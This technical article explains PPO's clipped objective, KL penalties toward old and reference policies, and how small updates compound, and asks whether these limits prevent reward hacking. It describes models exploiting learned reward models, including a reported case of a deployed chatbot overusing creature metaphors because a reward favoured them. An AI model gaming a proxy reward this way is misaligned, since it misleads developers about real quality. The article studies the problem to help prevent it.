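# PPO's Clipped Updates and KL Penalty, and Whether They Prevent Reward Hacking

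## Reinforcement learning on language models and how rewards get exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models apply it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They use it to make a chatbot's answers more helpful, or to make a model better at mathematics and programming. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, is a standard algorithm for this training. PPO limits how far the model moves at each update. The classic recipes for language models also penalize the model for diverging from a frozen copy of itself from before reinforcement learning began.

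The score used in reinforcement learning is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and a model can learn to raise the score without getting better. Researchers call this reward hacking. People often argue that keeping the model close to its starting point guards against reward hacking.

### One training iteration

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and samples one. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as this probability distribution over the next token.

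*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook, describes the training loop. It begins with a batch of prompts, one of which might ask for a short summary of a forum post. The policy samples a response token by token until it reaches an end marker. A response sampled for training is called a *rollout*. A separate model or program takes the prompt and response and returns a number, the *reward*. In the classic set-up, a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *reference model*, also computes the probability it would have given each token. An optimizer then changes the policy's weights so that some of the sampled tokens become more probable in their context and others less. The loop repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches.

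The simplest rule for changing the weights θ has this form:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and the gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The multiplier $A_t$ is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the token or the whole response did than expected. The update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

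The raw reward could serve as the multiplier, but it would be a noisy one. If every summary in a batch scores between 6 and 8, raw rewards push all of them up, the poor ones included, and only the differences between the pushes carry information. Subtracting an expected reward removes the common part. PPO gets this expectation from a *critic*, a second language model that learns to predict, at every token, how much reward is still to come. Say the critic predicts 0.4 after the fifth word of the summary and 0.6 after the sixth. If the sixth word earned no reward of its own, its advantage is about 0.2. (PPO usually blends such differences over many later tokens.)

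Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each token gets an advantage of about +1.7 in the right answers and about −0.6 in the wrong ones.

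The optimizer often takes several steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, so PPO compares it with a snapshot of that earlier policy, called the *old policy*. PPO replaces this snapshot at every iteration, while the reference model normally stays the same for the whole run.

Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. A *sparse* reward is a single number at the end of a response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used a sparse reward, with a reward model that scored only complete summaries. A *dense* reward arrives at many tokens or steps within the response, such as when a model grades each step of a chain of reasoning. Dense rewards help identify which part of a long response deserves credit, but they also give the policy more scores to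 exploit.

### Where the reward comes from

Nobody has a formula for a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, collected about 65,000 human judgments instead, each a choice between two summaries of the same Reddit post, and trained a *reward model* to predict the choices. A reward model is itself a language model, but its last layer outputs one number for a whole response. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, links the scores $r$ of two responses to the probability that a person prefers the first:

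$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding 10 to every score would not change any of the predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

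*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended the method from summaries to general requests. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. These accuracies are reasonable given that the labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

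Those figures hold for responses like the ones in the comparison data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why this makes the reward model less accurate. The reward model learns from pairs of responses that the starting model wrote. Because it cannot match human judgment everywhere, training finds the parameters that give the least error on those pairs. Once the policy writes different text, other parameters would generally fit better, but the original ones still produce the rewards. More comparisons of the same kind do not solve the problem, because they only give a more exact estimate of the parameters that best fit the starting model's responses. The paper demonstrates the problem in a toy experiment with a two-dimensional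 action, a bumpy reward surface and a very small reward model. The reward model ranked actions well around the starting policy and worse as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Developers of large models run into the same problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, reports that training often became unstable or collapsed when prompts differed from the reward model's training data. The developers limited training with the reward model to prompts from its own dataset and left out mathematics and competitive programming. Larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses better.

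Some learned rewards, however, remain reliable as the policy drifts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a language-model judge whose scores are calibrated probabilities that an answer is correct. The experiment ran for 100 training steps on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and compared all 25,600 sampled answers with an answer key. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short, and questions with an answer key are an easier case than helpfulness. Still, the result suggests that whether drift is safe depends on the quality of the reward as well as on how far the policy drifts.

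For some tasks, a program can compute a *verifiable reward* by checking the model's output, such as by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a test suite on the model's code. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, judges verifiable rewards "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models". However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule-based maths reward often adds a term for correctness to a term for the right answer format, so a wrong answer in the right format can still earn some reward.

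Ackermann and colleagues use the term *proxy reward* for learned reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges. The *true reward* is what the developers want. It is rarely available during training, so experiments on reward hacking often substitute a ground-truth check or a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for the human.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls. When the proxy is a learned reward model, researchers also call it overoptimization. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, distinguishes among exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, and tampering with the environment in which the tests run. This distinction matters here because the usual argument for a KL penalty concerns learned rewards.

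Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts, because the measure itself is flawed. Lambert's examples are long, confident responses that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in deployed models. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". One training reward was meant to encourage that personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets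 OpenAI audited, this reward favoured responses with creature words over responses to the same task without them, so mentioning creatures had become an easy way to score as playful.

The habit spread to samples without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. Such mentions grew there by nearly the same proportion, and some of the model's outputs that mentioned goblins ended up in later training data. OpenAI removed the faulty reward signal and filtered the data. The damage was trivial, but nobody intended the behaviour, and OpenAI took several months to trace the cause.

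### KL divergence

To say how far a policy has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same options it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

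Take a position where only two tokens are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the policy from the reference is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

With the order reversed, the sum is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, and the order of the two distributions must be stated. The KL penalty in language-model training puts the policy first. Sources name the two orders inconsistently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the policy-first version the forward KL, while Lambert calls it the reverse KL.

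The order matters in practice. A policy that always picks the same one of the two tokens diverges from the even reference by only 0.69 nats. But if the reference gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the divergence is about 2.8 nats, and it grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* makes the general point that the penalty strongly punishes a policy for doing what the base model never does, but does not force it to do everything the base model does.

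The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the responses the policy writes. Training code estimates it by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for each sampled token from the policy's, then summing the differences over the response.

### Two limits under one name

The phrase "KL constraint" can refer to either of two limits. One keeps the policy close to the old policy, the snapshot that generated the current batch, and so controls how fast the policy changes. PPO's clipping is a rough substitute for this limit, though it works on the probabilities of individual sampled tokens and doesn't compute a KL divergence. The KL penalty applies the other limit, which keeps the policy close to the reference model and so controls how far it moves in total.

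A policy can change only slightly in each iteration and still drift far from where it started. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 1%, and each iteration multiplies that probability by 1.2. After 20 iterations it is 38%. If we consider only whether the policy picks this token or another, the KL divergence between successive policies never exceeds 0.01 nats, but the divergence between the final policy and the starting one is 1.1 nats. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026), a paper on an alternative to clipping, states that PPO's clipping places no hard bound on cumulative drift, and that the old policy and the reference model "serve different purposes".

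The limit on each update and the penalty toward the reference model are easy to confuse because both are called trust regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the penalty a trust-region penalty, while Lambert uses "trust region" for the band around the old policy within which PPO takes full steps. The difference has become more important with recent training recipes for tool-using agents. Lambert reports that these recipes, including those for the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty toward a reference model and concentrate on drift from the policy that generated the samples. Such a recipe can strictly limit each update without limiting how far the model moves over the whole of training.

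The claim to be tested is that limits of this sort stop a model from exploiting a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues made an early version of this claim in 2020, saying that the KL penalty keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data. The InstructGPT paper likewise added its penalty to mitigate overoptimization, and Ackermann and colleagues call staying in the region where the reward model is accurate the main purpose of the penalty. This reasoning supports a limit tied to the reference model, because much of the reward model's training data came from that model or something close to it. It gives no reason to expect protection from a limit tied to the old policy, because the old policy changes as training proceeds.

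Even the case for penalizing divergence from the reference model is disputed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. Much depends on whether exploiting the reward model's errors requires a large KL divergence from the reference model, and some exploits require only a small one. If a reference model mentioned goblins in 1% of its responses and the policy did so in 10%, that habit alone could add as little as 0.14 nats per response to the KL divergence.

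## How PPO's clipped objective limits each policy update

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch before discarding it. The basic update rule multiplies each token's gradient by its advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that applying this rule repeatedly to the same data often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

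For example, suppose the old policy gave the word "therefore" a probability of 0.10 at some point in a proof and sampled it, and the proof turned out better than expected. That is a reason to make the word somewhat more likely. But the batch does not change between steps, so every step applies the same positive advantage, and the word's probability can climb to 0.9 from one sample. Nothing in the batch can correct this, because it contains no proofs that the new policy wrote.

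PPO's method of limiting each policy update simplifies an older one, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO's theory also shows what such a limit can guarantee.

### The trust region

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, asked how far a policy can move before the old batch stops being a reliable guide. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games, but the theory carries over to text if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. Then

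$$J(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_t\Big]$$

The advantages $A_t$ are those of the old policy. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count less. The new policy is better than the old one if the tokens it picks have positive advantages on average. But that average is taken over text from the new policy, which does not exist yet.

TRPO therefore maximizes a substitute, the *surrogate objective*:

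$$L(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t A_t\Big], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This average is taken over rollouts already collected. The factor $r_t$, the *probability ratio*, reweights each sampled token, so a token that the new policy is twice as likely to pick gets twice the weight. However, the surrogate does not correct for how changes to earlier tokens affect later contexts. If the new policy starts its proofs differently, it will reach contexts that the batch hardly covers.

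For a very small step this omission does no harm, since the surrogate and the real objective have the same value and the same gradient at the old policy. For larger steps, Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. One of their proofs imagines the two policies acting side by side, coupled so that they pick the same action with a probability of at least 1 − α at every position. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first action on which they differ. The error comes only from cases in which they differ at least twice, so it grows with α². The smallest α that works everywhere is the largest *total variation distance* between the policies in any state. This distance is half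 the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it lies between 0 and 1. Its square never exceeds the KL divergence, which is how KL enters the bound.

The right-hand side of the bound equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$ when the new policy is the same as the old one. So any new policy that raises the right-hand side also raises the reward, and repeating the procedure never makes the policy worse. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on language models, notes that the same guarantee holds when the two policies in the KL term are swapped.

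Taken literally, the bound permits only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600 times the largest advantage. An update that moved the policy by 0.01 nats would incur a penalty of 396 times the largest advantage, while the surrogate could increase by at most 100 times that advantage. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximizes the surrogate subject to a hard limit, δ, on the average KL divergence from the old policy. Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in their robot experiments. They replaced the maximum over states with the average because the maximum is infeasible to check in a large problem.

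Replacing the penalty with a limit improved results in practice. A closely related method with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the two easier control problems but never learned to make a simulated robot hop or walk forward, while TRPO learned both gaits. The average-KL limit began as a heuristic, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived a bound, in terms of δ, on how much worse a single update can make the policy.

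Language models need a different version of the theory, because training usually does not discount later tokens. With γ = 1, the constant C is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound for responses of at most T tokens, in which the penalty is

$$2\,R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance at any position. For responses of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty reaches 1 at a distance of about 0.0007, and from there the bound guarantees nothing useful. Qi and colleagues also give a second bound, which adds up the average distance at each token and is less strict for long responses. Both bounds explain why small updates are safer, but neither gives a usable setting.

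In all of these results, "better" means a higher reward as measured in training. If that reward comes from a flawed reward model, the guarantee is only that the flawed score will not fall. A policy could therefore improve steadily in TRPO's sense while its true reward declined.

### The clipped objective

TRPO has practical drawbacks. It solves a constrained optimization problem at every update, which requires information about the curvature of the KL divergence, and it doesn't work with some common network designs, such as those that share weights between the policy and the critic. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO in 2017 to keep TRPO's reliability while using only ordinary gradient steps. Its main objective is

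$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With the usual setting ε = 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. (Some training code also clips the reward itself, which is a separate operation.)

Suppose first that the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and that the token's advantage is +1. At a ratio of 1.1, which is inside the band, both terms equal 1.1, and raising the probability further raises the objective. Above a ratio of 1.2, the second term stays at 1.2 and the minimum selects it, so at a ratio of 1.3 the objective is still 1.2 and the gradient from this token is zero. PPO therefore stops pushing the token's probability up when it reaches 0.12.

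When the advantage is −1, lowering the token's probability improves the objective while the ratio is inside the band. At a ratio of 0.9, for example, both terms equal −0.9. At 0.7, the first term is −0.7 and the second is −0.8, so the minimum is −0.8. It stays there however far the ratio falls, so PPO stops pushing the token's probability down once it reaches 0.08.

The ratio can also leave the band in the wrong direction. All tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens may raise this token's probability to 0.15 even though its advantage is negative. The ratio is then 1.5, the unclipped term is −1.5, and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so PPO pushes the probability back down. Likewise, if the ratio of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.7, PPO pushes its probability back up.

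| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes up | Pushes up | No push |
| Negative | No push | Pushes down | Pushes down |

For each token, the objective takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped values. This limits how much a change in the ratio can raise the objective, but not how much it can lower it. The clipped objective is therefore a pessimistic bound that never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. It can still exceed the reward that the new policy would actually earn, because the surrogate itself may overestimate that reward.

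Clipping without the minimum works badly. With a negative advantage and a ratio of 1.5, the clipped term alone would be a constant −1.2, so the token would stay at a probability that the update had raised by mistake. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version on simulated robots, and it failed on every task.

The whole algorithm is a short loop:

1. Save the current policy as the old policy.
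2. Generate a batch of rollouts with it, and record the probability it gave to each sampled token.
3. Score the rollouts and compute the advantages, which then stay fixed.
4. Split the batch into small parts and take a gradient step on each, with freshly computed ratios. Go through the whole batch several times; each pass is an *epoch*.
5. Discard the batch and start again from the updated policy.

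The 2017 version also trains the critic in step 4 and can add a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices.

At the first gradient step on a new batch, the policy is the same as the old policy, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient is that of the basic update rule. Clipping can change the update only from the second step on, so it has almost no effect in a run that takes just one step per batch.

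### The alternative: a KL penalty against the old policy

Schulman and colleagues also tested a second way to limit updates, which stays closer to TRPO's theory. It leaves the ratio unclipped and subtracts a penalty:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[r_t A_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Unlike the penalty toward the reference model, this one measures divergence from the old policy, so it starts again from zero with every batch.

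A single value of β rarely suits a whole training run, so the algorithm adjusts it. After each update, the algorithm measures the average KL divergence from the old policy and compares it with a target. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. With a target of 0.01 nats, an update of 0.02 nats doubles β, and an update of 0.005 nats halves it. The new β applies only to the next batch, so an occasional update overshoots the target by a lot.

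The 2017 paper compared these options on seven simulated robotics tasks. Each setting had 21 runs, three per task, and each run lasted one million time steps. The researchers rescaled the scores on each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

| Limit on each update | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, **0.82**, 0.70 |
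| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, **0.74**, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, **0.72**, 0.69 |

The score without any limit is negative because on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, training left the policy far worse than random. The gap between having a limit and having none is much larger than any gap between the methods. Clipping with ε = 0.2 came first, but clipping with ε = 0.3 did worse than the best setting of either penalty. The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the ranking is weak evidence about language models. Clipping became the standard choice at least partly because it needs only a few changed lines of code and no KL computation.

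### What clipping leaves unbounded

When the ratio for a token with a positive advantage rises above 1.2, that token's gradient vanishes, but nothing pulls the ratio back. Clipping therefore does not keep the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, although people often describe it that way. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo et al., 2024) points out that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region and that the policy can step arbitrarily far outside this range and not return.

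A ratio can leave the band in several ways. One large gradient step can move it from 1.1 to 1.6. Gradients from other samples may then keep pushing it in the same direction, because similar contexts use the same weights. Optimizers with momentum also repeat part of their earlier steps. Wang and colleagues proved that a ratio already outside the band moves further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points the same way as the token's own unclipped gradient. In a sample of one million actions from their benchmark tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task.

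They also measured the ratios at the end of each round of updates. On three simulated robots, Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the band. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, although the band's upper limit was 1.2.

Clipping still had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues removed it or widened the band to ε = 0.6, ratios and KL divergences grew much larger and training failed on all tasks. They then tried to strengthen clipping with a variant that reverses the objective's slope outside the band, so that the gradient pushes the ratio back. Their final method applies a KL penalty against the old policy, but only when the divergence has passed a threshold and the change has improved the surrogate. This method reached the target score on Walker2d after about 244,000 time steps, where PPO needed 454,000. On easy tasks it was no better than PPO.

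The policy can change a great deal even if the sampled action's ratio stays inside the clipping range. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. The new policy gives them 0.5, nearly 0.5 and nearly 0. The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever there are at least three possible actions.

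*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial defence, arguing that TRPO's guarantee depends on total variation distance and uses KL divergence only as a convenient upper bound on that distance. If every ratio lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the total variation distance is at most ε. In the three-token example, it is only 0.2 even when the KL divergence is infinite.

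The defence is correct, but it requires a bound on the ratio of every possible token in every context, and clipping acts only on the tokens in the batch. If all ratios stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL divergence would also be small, at most ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. But if only a sampled token with a probability of 0.01 stays in that range, the other 99% of the probability can move to any other tokens, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.99. So the choice between KL and total variation matters less than whether the limit covers all tokens or only the sampled ones.

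Sun and colleagues found that the ratios did not stay in the band. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with ε = 0.1 (a band of 0.9 to 1.1) and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. They grew further with more epochs per batch. Sun and colleagues propose dropping clipping, tracking the average distance of the ratios from 1, and stopping work on a batch once this average passes a threshold. This method did significantly better than PPO on many control tasks.

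If clipping doesn't keep the ratios within bounds, a small learning rate may be what keeps PPO's updates small. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) removed clipping and retuned the other settings. On all eight robot tasks, a small learning rate alone kept the average KL divergence between successive policies small for up to 30 epochs per batch. Beyond that, successive policies often diverged, and rewards were already lower at 20 and 30 epochs. Garg and colleagues concluded that clipping mainly discards outliers, since a few tokens with extreme ratios can otherwise dominate the gradient. When they replaced PPO's clipping steps with a robust average that reduces the effect of outliers, performance came close to PPO's on seven of the eight tasks.

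This seems to contradict the 2017 table, in which training without a limit performed very poorly. Tuning probably explains the difference. The 2017 comparison varied only the settings of each limit, while Garg and colleagues chose a learning rate that suited training without clipping. How much clipping contributes depends on the number and size of the steps the optimizer takes on each batch.

The result does not carry over easily to language models. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, even though learning rates in this kind of training are only around one millionth. This happened partly because language-model training usually uses one program to generate text and another to compute gradients, and the two give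 slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Without a trust region, this mismatch grew during training.

Qi and colleagues stabilized training with a method that didn't limit its updates by blocking only the updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates.

### Ratio clipping in language models

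A robot controller may have a handful of joints to move, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them very improbable at any given point. PPO's limit on probability ratios affects common and rare tokens very differently.

Qi and colleagues compare two changes in a token's probability. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the band, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, just inside the band, although 19% has moved. The total variation distance is half the average of $|r_t - 1|$ over the tokens the old policy might have sampled. PPO checks $|r_t - 1|$ only for the token it did sample, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

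The second change is also worrying because the gradient on the sampled token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) grows about sixteenfold as the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, all within the permitted band. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) found that when PPO punishes a token, the gradient often grows as the probability falls, until clipping cuts it off. The logit gradient is proportional to π(1 − π), which is largest at a probability of 0.5.

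The main concern about rare tokens has been that the upper limit holds back new behaviour. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, fell quickly under ordinary PPO or GRPO. A token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching a ratio of 1.2, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops. Rewarded tokens that were rare therefore gain probability more slowly than those that were already common, and the model's answers become increasingly similar.

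DAPO's solution, called Clip-Higher, sets the two limits separately and raises only the upper one. Qi and colleagues use defaults of 0.2 below and 0.28 above, a band from 0.8 to 1.28. The difference compounds over iterations. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and rises to the limit every time passes 0.5 after 16 iterations instead of 22. DAPO does not loosen the lower limit because that would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero, and the model would then never sample them again.

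Later work mostly supports this. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) found that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, while clipping at the upper limit reduces it. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, found that a higher upper limit lessened the fall in entropy in models that had already been through alignment training. *BAPO* (2025) found that a higher upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy, while a looser lower limit worsened both. BAPO therefore adjusts the limits during training.

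Qi and colleagues removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both worked best. They agree with *BAPO* that loosening only the lower limit eventually hurts performance, but their results suggest that raising the upper limit is not enough by itself.

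Other methods change what the ratio measures. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage but clips each token separately, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a mismatch. Methods with *sequence-level* ratios remove this mismatch by computing and clipping one ratio for the whole response. The plain ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios, and it quickly becomes extreme. For example, 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each give a product of 2.7. A common solution is to take the geometric mean, which is 1.001 in this example. However, an average can hide a large local change. If one token's ratio is 10 and the other 999 are 1, the geometric mean is only 1.002. The paper also covers SAPO, which reduces the gradient gradually instead of cutting it off at the edge of the band.

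Qi and colleagues propose DPPO, which replaces the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence between the old and new policies and blocks an update when that estimate is too large. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The move from 0.0001 to 0.01 then counts as about 0.01 and the move from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as 0.19, so a threshold between the two allows the first and blocks the second. In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO trained faster and more stably than GRPO with Clip-Higher.

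With a learned reward model, DPPO also raised the reward model's score faster than GRPO did, and to a higher final level, on both chat models tested. One of the resulting models also did very well on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of chat quality, so the gain was probably not all reward hacking. But the experiment shows that a better limit on each update lets training raise the proxy reward more efficiently, even where the proxy is wrong.

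### How small updates add up

Even if clipping kept every ratio inside the band, a token with a positive advantage could still become 20% more likely in each iteration, because the band moves with the old policy. After 50 iterations at a ratio of 1.2, the token's probability would have grown by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. A token that began at a probability of 0.0001, too rare to appear in most batches, would then be at 0.91.

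With an upper limit of 1.28, the same growth takes 37 iterations. Any overshoot becomes permanent in the same way. If a ratio rises to 4 in one iteration, the next iteration starts from the new probability, and the ratio resets to 1.

Clipping therefore limits how much the policy changes in each update, but not how far it can move over many updates. The advantages, which are computed from the reward, determine the direction of each update. If a reward model consistently overrates some phrase, the phrase gets a positive advantage in each batch that contains it, and PPO can make it dominant in a few dozen updates without leaving the clipping range in any of them.

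## Why fresh samples of long reasoning chains are expensive

PPO discards its rollouts after each iteration and generates new ones with the updated policy. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers a maths problem, and generating such responses often takes more time than the rest of training. Using each rollout for more updates would save much of that time. The probability ratio allows some reuse by correcting for the difference between the policy that wrote a response and the policy being trained, but the correction is reliable only while that difference is small.

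### How old samples lose their value

*Importance sampling* uses the ratio to reweight old samples. The exact weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the weight is about 2.7 for a 1,000-token response and 8.8 million for a 16,000-token one.

In practice some ratios lie above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but the weights still spread out. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation s of 0.02, so that the two policies typically disagree by about 2% on a token. That is a KL divergence of only 0.0002 nats per token. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution and the weights w average 1, the average squared weight over T tokens is

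$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{T s^2}$$

Dividing the number of old responses by this figure gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of fresh responses that would give an equally precise estimate.

| Response length | Average squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 old responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.5 | 670 |
| 4,000 tokens | 5.0 | 202 |
| 16,000 tokens | 602 | 1.7 |

At 16,000 tokens, a few responses have enormous weights and the rest have almost no influence. Distance between the policies matters even more than length, because doubling the typical disagreement to 4% has the same effect as making the responses four times as long. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, also note that the variance of exact weights can grow exponentially with response length.

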